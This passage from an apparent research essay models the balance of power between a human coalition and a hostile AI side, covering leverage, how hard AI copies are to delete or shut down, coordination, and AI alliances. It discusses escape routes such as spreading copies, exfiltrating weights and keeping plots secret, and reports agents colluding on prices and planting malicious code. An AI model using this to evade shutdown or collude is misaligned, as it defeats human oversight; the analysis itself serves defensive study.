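They also cite evidence from human conflicts that trade makes people less willing to fight. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today, and Israelis who were randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is much weaker when applied to a trading partner that might learn to do everything the other side does.

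The argument assumes that human labour stays valuable to AI. Salib and Goldstein do not expect people to remain better than AI at physical work for very long, so they rely on *comparative advantage*. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it in an hour because her half hour is worth $500. An AI that is better than people at everything might likewise hire them to look after its servers, so that it could save its computing power for something more valuable.

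This works only if the worker doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips gains by hiring them. But they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Morales's claim that power grids are the real bottleneck is therefore not reassuring. Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports the IEA's finding that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would, if all were built, need more electricity than current peak demand.

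For now this is mostly a shortage of cables, turbines and transformers, which people can help build. It would become dangerous if AI no longer needed their help and had a use for all the energy they consumed. Comparative advantage also guarantees only that people are worth hiring at some wage, which could be too low to live on.

### When a stronger AI would leave people something

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, starts from a worse position for humans. His AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's advantages one at a time.

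Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI. It must then choose between taking everything now and taking a moderate amount each year. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year once people have left, and T what it gets every year if it takes less and they stay. With d as the value today of one unit next year, moderation pays if

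d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, then d must be at least two thirds. An AI that values next year's zinc at least two thirds as much as this year's will leave people enough to keep them producing.

The same inequality applies if there are no rivals and people are trapped. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, so a patient AI would tax them instead, as a long-lived dictator might. In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so people can produce just enough to live on. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance.

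He concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. He expects AI to be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan. That seems hasty, because an AI that expects a newer model to replace it within months has a reason to hurry, unless it cares about what its successor will achieve.

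The argument depends on AI wanting what people produce and getting less of it without them, which means T is greater than s in the inequality. Suppose the AI could get 40 units a year by seizing the mines and running them with robots. Then s would equal T, d would have to be at least 1, and no amount of patience would protect anyone. The threat to stop producing would also fail, because the AI would get just as much without people.

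Thompson separately considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people could pay it to stop if such a deal were easy enough to define and enforce, but it isn't obvious what people could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

His standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low. He applies the same reasoning to an AI that enslaves people and gives them food and health care because healthy slaves produce more. Those people have already lost by the definition of power used here.

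### Losing leverage without a conflict

People could also lose their leverage with no AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that companies and states serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions can prosper while giving less weight to what people want. These changes reinforce one another, as when companies use profits from automation to influence the law. Nobody has to plan this, and each decision to hand more work to AI can be sensible.

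Extending the Shapley example shows how sensible decisions by individual companies could lower the human side's share. Suppose ten companies make up the human side and divide its share equally. Each can save 3 by dismissing the staff who know how to work without AI, which lowers h by 10. The human share then falls by 5, or 0.5 per company, so a company that acts alone gains 2.5. If all ten do it, h falls from 100 to zero, and each company saves 3 but loses 5 from its share.

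Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will become a cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. The second assumption is easier to dispute. Pensioners in many countries do well even though few employers need their work, because they can vote and the law protects their savings. Some governments funded by oil share the revenue generously with their citizens, while others mostly ignore them. Leverage may matter less where rights are strong, but people would then depend on institutions to keep respecting those rights after the practical reasons to do so had weakened.

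Epoch AI's survey shows that people are delegating work to AI, though AI still does only part of most tasks. Two other trends would be better warnings that humans are losing economic leverage: the time organizations would need to return to working without AI, and the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages. Finance ministries already publish figures for the second.

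## Killability: how hard each side is to disable or destroy

Hobbes's *Leviathan* argues that people are equal because even the weak can kill the strong, either by "secret machination" or by "confederacy with others" who face the same danger. If humans could disable or destroy an AI side in similar ways, a human coalition that would lose most fights against it could still make it cautious.

Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest is false for our closest relatives. Gintis and colleagues cite cases in which three or four male chimpanzees attacked another for twenty minutes without managing to kill him. Even a sleeping male wakes up and fights back. Hunting weapons made people easier to kill. Gintis and colleagues quote the anthropologist James Woodburn, who observed that any man in a hunter-gatherer band, however weak or cowardly, can secretly kill someone he regards as a threat.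 Nobody can guard against an ambush, so having much more wealth or power than others is dangerous. When warnings and ostracism fail to stop a bully, the band delegates one of its members, usually a close relative of the bully, to kill him.

In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) doubts that weapons were decisive. The first signs that humans were becoming less aggressive date from about 300,000 years ago, when no new weapon seems to have appeared. People already had sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago, and the earliest known arrows are less than 70,000 years old. He thinks language made the difference, because it let people plan a killing so carefully that the victim had no chance to fight back or gather allies.

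This disagreement affects what a human coalition would need to disable an AI system. If weapons were enough, the coalition mainly needs the means to shut the system down. If secret planning was essential, the coalition also has to plan without the AI side noticing, which is difficult for people who write their messages with AI and send them over networks the AI side may be able to read.

The evidence for either explanation is thin. Wrangham admits that nobody seems to have formally modelled when it pays subordinates to kill a dominant male. In a passage quoted in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, he also says that past execution rates are impossible to quantify. The Times Higher Education reviewer of *The Goodness Paradox* points out that only five of the 25 killings recorded over fifty years among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari were planned sneak attacks.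 One a decade seems too few to have reshaped human nature. The low rate is less of a problem for the claim that the threat of being killed kept bullies in check, since people seldom have to carry out a threat that works.

Gintis and colleagues argue that once people could accumulate wealth, would-be rulers used it to protect themselves again, by controlling allies and paying guards. An AI side with money could similarly pay people to host its backups and protect its buildings.

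### Why killability can matter more than strength

Suppose a strong party would win a fight nine times in ten and gain 1 by winning. Whichever way the fight goes, the weaker party has a chance q of killing it, in which case the strong party gains nothing and loses everything it has, worth 10. If it has nothing else to lose, its expected payoff from fighting is

0.9(1 − q) − 10q,

which is positive only if q is below 8.3%. A one-in-ten chance of dying is therefore enough to deter it.

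A backup does far more than extra strength to raise the highest q at which the strong party would still fight. Doubling its strength raises its chance of winning from 90% to 95%, but raises that limit only to 8.7%. If a working copy elsewhere reduces the loss from 10 to 0.5, fighting is worthwhile for any q below 64%.

Deterrence of this kind works only on a party that wants to survive, or needs to survive to achieve its aims. The threat of deletion might not deter an AI system that expected a successor to pursue the same goals. Being easy to kill can also make a party more aggressive, because it has a reason to strike first if it expects an attack.

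### What would count as killing an AI

When a person dies, their body, memories and intentions all go at once. For an AI system, these are separate. A running copy is a *process* on a computer, and the model itself is a file of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Someone who wanted to kill it could stop the process, delete the weights or take away the hardware:

| Action | What survives | What the AI side needs to recover |
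|---|---|---|
| Stop every running process | Weights, saved notes and hardware | Someone or something to restart it |
| Delete every copy of the weights | Hardware, perhaps notes | One missed copy, or a newly trained model |
| Remove the hardware or its power | Weights and notes in storage | Other chips with enough memory |

Stopping a running AI model is quick, but so is restarting it. Deleting the model is permanent if every copy is deleted, but it is very hard to prove that none remain. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a wallet. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, nobody can hope to delete every copy.

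Running the model is much harder than storing it. If each chip has 300 gigabytes of fast memory, the weights alone need more than three chips. A stored copy can do nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware, so a coalition that controls the chips can tolerate some surviving copies. But people need the same chips for their own work.

A restored copy of an AI system might not be hostile. If the original turned against people because of its instructions or something it learned while running, an old backup might contain no information about the conflict. If the cause lay in the weights, any copy could restart the conflict. The coalition would therefore need to know why the system turned hostile before deciding how thoroughly to destroy it.

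### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a coalition attacks every copy of an AI system at once and destroys each with probability 0.99. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all N copies is 0.99 multiplied by itself N times:

| Copies | Chance of destroying all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

To have a 90% chance of eliminating all 1,000 copies, the coalition could have at most about a 1 in 9,500 chance of missing any given copy. N is the number of places that hold the weights, which may be far smaller than the millions of agents the world's chips could run, because all the agents in a data centre may load the same file.

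However, the outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because copies share buildings, power lines and suppliers. Suppose the 1,000 copies run in ten data centres, a hundred in each, and cutting the power to a centre stops every copy in it with probability 0.99. If the centres are independent of each other, the chance of stopping all the copies is about 90%. If all ten centres depend on one grid that the coalition can switch off with the same reliability, the chance is 99%, up from almost zero when the copies were independent, even though each copy is as likely to survive as before. A power cut leaves the files on the disks, so the coalition would have to keep the power off or erase the files before restoring it.

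Shared dependence helps the coalition if even one surviving copy is too many, but it can hurt if the AI side needs many copies to be dangerous. On average, ten of the 1,000 copies survive whether their outcomes are independent or they all depend on a single grid. With independent outcomes, the number is nearly always close to ten, while with a single grid there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 survive and a 99% chance that none do.

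A second attack raises the chance of destroying all 1,000 independent copies from 0.004% to 90%, if each survivor again has a 1% chance of escaping and none has made new copies in the meantime. But some copies may survive the first attack because they are better hidden. If five are on machines that nobody has thought to search, repeating the attack on the other 995 will leave those five intact.

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so switching off one would not stop them. They would be much harder to disable if they were hidden on unknown machines, but the companies know where their data centres are and can send someone to switch them off.

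### Emergency options against an AI that has spread

Vermeer (2025) considers a much harder case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND. He examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice and worldwide, against an AI that threatened catastrophe. He assumes, without presenting evidence, that the AI could copy itself across the world's computers.

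The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless, metal-clad building cuts the field's strength to a tenth, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without detonating a weapon. The pulses might also wreck power grids that people need more than the AI does, and other nuclear states could easily mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

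A global internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together, but it would not remove the AI from machines it already occupied. Vermeer considers causing a shutdown by disrupting the system that routes traffic, disrupting the one that translates domain names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

The internet's naming system looks like the easiest target, since twelve organizations run its central servers and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would probably keep working for about a day because other computers store copies of the records, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private networks and satellites could still carry traffic.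 People would also have to hunt down the AI's remaining copies without the internet and bear the economic cost of losing it.

Vermeer's last option is to fight the rogue AI with specialized AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue's copies and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue might have to rely on machines it had broken into. But restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win, and without them people could end up with two rogue AIs. Vermeer thinks specialized AI is more likely to work than the other options, but calls it highly speculative.

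He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis. His results describe something close to the worst case, because he deliberately leaves out local measures. If authorities know which machines to target, he thinks cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than using a pulse. He also imagines an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which would remove much of the leverage people have today.

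An AI system that runs in a few dozen known buildings whose owners want to cooperate is far easier to kill than the one Vermeer describes, even though the model could be identical. A system may therefore become much harder to kill while a coalition waits for better evidence.

### Finding out who is attacking

A coalition also has to know whom it is fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, called Robot Insurgency, that RAND began running in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers in a crisis set within the next 12 to 18 months.

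In the first part of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

In all four runs, the players debated who was behind the attack, and their preferred response depended on the answer. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to act before any Chinese move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time.

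Mistaking who the attacker is could greatly reduce a coalition's chance of disabling it. Suppose a strike on the right target works nine times in ten, but the coalition has only an even chance of choosing that target. The coalition then succeeds 45% of the time. A perfect weapon would increase this to only 50%, whereas an 80% chance of choosing correctly would increase it to 72% with the original weapon.

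The players also doubted that the government could shut down vehicles, robots and infrastructure on a large scale. They had no list of what to unplug first, and they would have needed help from the companies that built the systems, some of them abroad. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI.

That last judgment is weak evidence about a real conflict, because the designers had decided that the AI would be everywhere. They also withheld the attacker's identity, so the exercises can't show how long it would take to identify a real attacker. The exercises are more useful for showing what experienced people would want to know before acting.

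The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Both measures make sense whoever the attacker is. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* similarly argues that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI acting on its own would also stop a hostile state or company using one.

### How hard people are to disable

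People cannot restore themselves from backups, but there are more than eight billion of them, spread over most of the world's land. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a RAND project he led on whether AI could cause human extinction. His team hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, then looked for scenarios that would prove this wrong. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, but they could not rule it out.

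Vermeer's team thought an AI could cause human extinction only if it made extinction its objective, gained control of the physical systems needed to cause it, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep operating once society began to collapse. An AI skilled enough to take control of physical systems would probably also be good at persuasion and concealment, so multiplying the probabilities of these conditions as if they were independent would understate the danger.

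A human coalition can lose long before humanity dies out. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, 80 million would survive, but probably no government or army could still oppose an AI side. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry. That point is more relevant to the balance of power because the conflict is over once people can no longer resist.

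Humanity survives if any sufficiently large group does, so every additional group makes it safer. A coalition is more fragile because it needs several things to work at once. If it needs electricity, communications and leadership, and each has an independent 80% chance of surviving an attack, the coalition has a 51% chance of keeping all three. A data centre has the same weakness, since it needs power, cooling and a network connection.

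Hackers have rarely done lasting damage on this scale. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly been useful for limited, tactical purposes and have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks AI will change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. If he is right, the historical record understates how easily an AI side could disable a human coalition by attacking its infrastructure. Records of how quickly infrastructure has recovered may be a better guide, because a month without power is much more disabling than an afternoon without it.

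### What could be measured

*Concentration of compute* is the easiest part of killability to measure. Economists measure concentration in a market by squaring each firm's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Doing the same with data centres accounts for differences in size, which a plain count ignores. If one site has 55% of the compute and nine others have 5% each, the squares add up to 0.325, so the ten sites are about as concentrated as three equal ones. The same calculation could group sites by power grid, owner or country, so that sites that would fail together count as one.

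Hobbes wrote that the number of allies people need for security depends on the enemy they fear. Similarly, the number of data centres an AI needs to be hard to disable depends on who is trying to disable it. Ten sites protect it much less against a coalition that can reach all of them within an hour than against one that needs a separate court order for each.

*Time to disable* should run from the decision to act until the last known copy stops. A company could measure it with unannounced drills, in which staff shut down a chosen model everywhere and record how long each site takes. The slowest site matters more than the average because the AI side needs only one running site to survive.

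This time is of little use unless we also know how quickly the weights could be copied out of the data centre. Sending a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but more than nine days if the data centre limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second. A coalition that needs a day to agree on a shutdown would be far too late in the first case but would act well before the transfer finished in the second. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

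*Cost to the attacker* includes everything the coalition destroys or disables along with its target. If the AI side uses 5% of a region's computing capacity and the coalition cuts power to the whole region, it switches off nineteen units of other people's computing for every unit of the AI's. Separate power switches for AI hardware would lower that ratio without making the coalition any stronger. A high ratio also makes a threat less believable, since few governments would black out their own cities over a minor incident.

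The same measurements apply to the human side. A government could test how long hospitals, water systems and military headquarters keep working without the grid or the internet, and how long it takes to restore service by hand. It could also count how many people have the authority to order a shutdown, and check whether others can take over if an attack cuts those people off.

The number of undiscovered copies is the hardest quantity to estimate, but biologists have a method for counting animals they cannot see. Two teams search independently and compare their lists. If one finds 80 copies, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists, the second team has found 60% of the first team's copies. If it has also found 60% of all the copies, there are 100 in total. Together the teams have found 92, so about eight are still missing. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard for both teams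 to find, as they would be if the AI side were trying to hide them.

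## How well humans and AI systems act together

Searching for hidden copies of an AI, shutting down data centres and restoring power by hand all require many people to agree on a plan and stick to it. One way to measure this coordination capacity is the synergy coefficient s, which compares what a group achieves with what its members' separate abilities predict. A group can score well on s and still decide too slowly in an emergency, so the time it takes to decide also matters, as does its defection rate, the share of members who break their commitments or join the other side.

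### 143,000 people against one chess player

In April 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, began a game on the website Chess.com against a team that anyone could join. Members had 24 hours to vote on each move, and the team played the most popular one. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that the team forced a draw after 32 moves. Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* adds that the game lasted 46 days, and that Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, had beaten about 70,000 people in a similar game the year before. Two games against different opponents can't show whether the extra 73,000 people helped.

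At move five, 35% of the team's voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short. Dane Mattson, one of the team's five coaches, said that the discussion later became more organized, with members looking out for moves that might lose the game. Some voters may have secretly consulted chess programs, though the vote at move five suggests that most did not.

The draw is a poor basis for estimating s, because a single draw is weak evidence that the sides were equal and the estimate depends on which members we count. Suppose the average member's rating was 1,700 points below Carlsen's. On the Elo scale, Carlsen would be about 18,000 times as strong as the average member, and 143,000 members would add up to about eight times his strength. If the sides were equal, s was about 0.12, which suggests very poor coordination. But members cast 508,000 votes in total,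 or about 16,000 per move, so only about one in nine voted on a typical move. Counting only the voters gives an s of about 1.1, which suggests excellent coordination.

Chess.com also did most of the organizing. Everyone on the team wanted the same result, the rules were fixed, and the team chose one move at a time, each by a deadline. Carlsen had to wait a day for each reply, and nobody on the team could defect to his side and take pieces with them. A coalition of governments would have to create most of these conditions itself, probably while the other side was already acting.

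### Why a shared interest is not enough

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who want the same thing may still fail to work for it. Suppose a coalition has ten equal members, and a contribution costs the member who makes it $5 but is worth $20 to the coalition as a whole. Each member gains only $2 from its own contribution and so won't make it, although each would be $15 better off if everyone contributed.

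However, a member who gets 40% of the benefit gains 8 and will contribute even if nobody else does. Olson therefore expected small groups, and groups with one dominant member, to do better than large groups of equals. Large groups need compulsion or a reward that only contributors receive. In the example with ten equal members, a reward worth more than 3 would be enough. Access to advanced chips might be such a reward. The number of governments that oppose an AI side is thus a poor proxy for how well they can coordinate, and the share of the benefit that would go to the largest of them may be a better one.

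The response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 shows how much the time a coalition takes to decide can vary. Within two days, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada announced that they would block the Russian central bank from using its reserves. The European Union adopted a ban on Russian crude oil arriving by sea 99 days after the invasion. The ban took effect 284 days after the invasion and exempted the pipeline oil that Hungary and some of its neighbours relied on.

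The freeze and the oil ban had the same opponent and mostly the same coalition members. But a few finance ministries and central banks could carry out the freeze with little harm to themselves, while the oil ban raised Europe's fuel costs and needed the consent of 27 governments. Shutting down AI systems that an economy depends on looks more like the oil ban. An AI opponent could copy a model out of an unrestricted data centre in minutes, so even two days is a long time to take to act.

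In March 2022, 141 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but only about forty imposed sanctions. Counting votes would have greatly overstated the size of the coalition that acted.

### How alliances can form suddenly

This record suggests that a human coalition would be slow and half-hearted, but the model in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Each individual in the model has an *affinity* for every other, which starts at zero and determines how likely it is to help that individual in a fight. When two individuals fight, bystanders who notice may join in. Allies who win raise their affinity for each other by 1, allies who lose raise it by 0.5, and opponents lower theirs by 0.5. Affinities also halve about every fourteen units of time, during which each individual starts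 about fourteen fights.

In the model, alliances grow because help leads to shared victories, which lead to more help. Individuals don't calculate whether an alliance would benefit them. If fights are rare or bystanders seldom notice them, goodwill fades before it can build up. Near a threshold, a small increase in group size, awareness of fights or readiness to interfere lets goodwill accumulate, and the group goes from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always support each other. If newcomers also inherit the friendships of a parent or role model, a single alliance can grow to include the whole group within several generations.

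Past disunity is a weak guide to what people would do in a crisis, because a group just short of the transition can look much like one nowhere near it. An attack that everybody noticed might push the group past that point. But alliances in the model take many fights to build, and people might get only a few against an AI side. Alliances also form less readily if losing together makes allies like each other less, so an early defeat could do lasting damage.

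In some simulations, an alliance of the whole group breaks up through internal quarrels once nobody is left outside it, while a single outsider can keep it stable. An AI side would be such an outsider, so its presence would help keep the human coalition united until the coalition won.

The model also gives large groups a large advantage, because it multiplies their members' average strength by the *square* of their number, a rule from military theory. Ten people of strength 1 therefore have a combined strength of 100, which amounts to an s of 10. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that hierarchy returned with the first states because control of weapons, information and food came to matter more than numbers. The same might well be true in a conflict with AI. They also warn against applying the model to people today, who do weigh costs and risks before joining.

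### What teams of AI agents can do

Copies of one model have the same training, so they need no time to learn each other's methods, and they can read each other's notes in seconds. Their most impressive joint work so far is in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how copies of its model Claude turned the theorem's proof into a form that a computer can check line by line. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

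*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a proof project in which one researcher worked with dozens of agents. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform called Prove2Me fixed this with a shared map of what remained to be proved. It also kept each statement in a separate file so that agents did not edit the same file.

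Anthropic then had 1,000 agents running a newer model repeat the work without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led, 999 helped, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, but they had a head start because Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results from the first proof. Mathematics also suits a team unusually well because the work splits into pieces, a computer rejects every faulty piece, and no opponent interferes.

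AI agents do much worse when the parts they each work on have to fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents often have to change the same code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that did both parts.

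The contest function turns this into a rough value for s. An agent that succeeds half the time is as strong as the task, so the strengths of two such agents add up to twice the task's. If the pair succeeds only a quarter of the time, it is a third as strong as the task, so s is about 1/6. The CooperBench documentation attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. These agents had little to gain by breaking commitments, so the broken commitments are a sign of unreliability more than disloyalty.

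Newer models still have the problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user and made the agents share a scarce resource. In one setting, the users' jobs needed more computing than the group's budget allowed. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6.

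Paliskara and colleagues suspect that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities, although the result looks like Olson's problem. When they added a leader and told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight did better than a single agent acting for everyone, but the largest teams did not. The researchers also measured how often agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent, which is close to a defection rate. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did.

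Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can pool what they know. Four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one. They could find the right one only by sharing the facts that each agent alone knew. Groups of the best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

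| Task | Team | One agent with the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two features to a program (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 25% success | About 50% |
| Sharing a computing budget (Opus 5) | 30% of the best possible result | 64% |
| Merging code before a deadline (Opus 5) | 81% of the best possible result | 92% |
| Booking urgent patients from scattered facts (Opus 5) | 70% success | 85% |
| Pooling facts among four agents (Mythos 5) | About 85% success | Nearly 100% |

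The AI side probably has no single value of s. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same amount of computing. Team performance ranged from 81% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that divides into parts, to 70% worse, on planning in which each step depends on the last. Searching thousands of networks for flaws resembles the financial analysis, while keeping a damaged data centre running under attack is more like the planning.

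Even a good result on divisible work may be weak evidence of cooperation. Anthropic had 45 agents look for software flaws while sharing a forum, and they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the cooperating agents processed about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the separate agents had to search the core code. Within the core code, both methods found about as many flaws per token.

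A low s can also rise quickly. In the clinic where agents booked urgent patients, adding three instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Governments rarely improve their coordination that much by changing written instructions.

### Shared blind spots

Copies of an AI model are similar, which helps them cooperate but also leads them to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

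Different models are less alike than copies of one model, but they still often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

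Putting such models to a vote may therefore produce worse answers than using the best model alone. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)). At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

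If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgments of N copies is only as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten. This limit applies to judgments, such as guessing what an opponent will do next, and not to work that the copies divide among themselves. It gives a human coalition an opening, because a deception that fools one copy may fool them all. People who take their advice from the same few models would have the same weakness.

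### Whether AIs would side with each other

The number of agents that would join an AI side depends partly on whether AIs with different developers and goals would ally. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, argues that they would, even without loyalty to one another. It gives the example of a tribal leader who offers to help one of two rival colonial powers against the other. The powers hate each other but negotiate constantly, while the leader visits only occasionally, so the rival learns of the offer and makes a better one before the first power has decided.

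AIs might exchange thousands of proposals in the time a human committee takes to read the first. According to the essay, they might also be able to inspect each other's code and then build a successor that pursues all their goals in agreed proportions. People who cannot check an AI's goals could not take part in such a deal with any confidence.

One reply to the essay objects that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that local peoples often picked a side. Some of those peoples did much better out of this than others. The same reply expects AIs that partly share human goals to form a coalition around those goals, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. People could also reward an AI for informing on the others. It would have reason to trust their offer because they have courts and contracts that they intend to keep using, whereas an AI plotting to break the law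 is asking its partners to trust its word. However, people might be unable to tell a true accusation from a false one.

Whether a group of AIs can keep a plot secret depends heavily on how independently they decide. Suppose ten AIs are considering a plot, each has a 10% chance of informing on the others, and one informer is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret about 35% of the time. If they reason so similarly that they all make the same choice, it stays secret 90% of the time. Today's models share blind spots, which could make them worse at judging a situation but better at keeping a conspiracy secret.

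Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market and told each to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they still matched each other's prices to the penny. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes real cases in which agents coordinated without being asked to.

But agents can also turn on each other. When Anthropic told three copies of a model to each rewrite the same program in a different programming language, they locked each other out and planted malicious code. Older models usually either settled the conflict by force or failed to settle it, while Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Agents that reached a truce often asked for a human to step in. These conflicts show that even copies of the same model won't necessarily act together. The experiment is much weaker evidence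 of how AIs from rival companies would behave if they were dividing up a whole society.

### Membership as an estimate

Anyone calculating the balance of power has to assign people, states and AI systems to sides, and each assignment could be wrong. The RAND players were unsure where to put China, and a simple count would have put Cortés's allies on the wrong side.

A bloc that changes sides takes its strength from one side and adds it to the other, as the two defectors did in the ten-person example. The bloc could be a country, a cloud company or all the agents that run on one model. Suppose the human coalition has a strength of 45, the AI side has 35, and a bloc of 20 could join either. The humans have a 65% chance of winning if the bloc joins them and a 45% chance if it joins the AI side.

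Someone who was wrongly certain of the bloc's loyalty would be off by 20 percentage points. They would have to underestimate the AI side's strength by a factor of about 2.3 to make an equally large error from that alone.

Blocs also watch each other. The 20 could be two blocs of 10. If the first joins the AI side, both sides have 45, and the second bloc decides which side is stronger. If both blocs want to be on the winning side, a rumour about the first could matter more than either bloc's strength.

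Developers could start measuring the loyalty of AI systems now. They could have models from several companies work on a shared project, instruct one of them to break a rule, and record how often the others report it, keep quiet or help. Comparing pairs of models from the same company with pairs from rival companies would provide evidence on the dispute about alliances. The others might report the violation much less often if the model breaking the rule could offer them something that advanced their goals.

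## Single-number measures of power and their record

A government deciding whether to confront an AI side could have separate estimates of strength, leverage, killability and coordination, and would probably ask someone to combine them into one number. Political scientists have spent more than fifty years trying to do this for states. Unlike people studying AI, they have a long list of real conflicts to check their numbers against.

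### Two indices that rank the same countries differently

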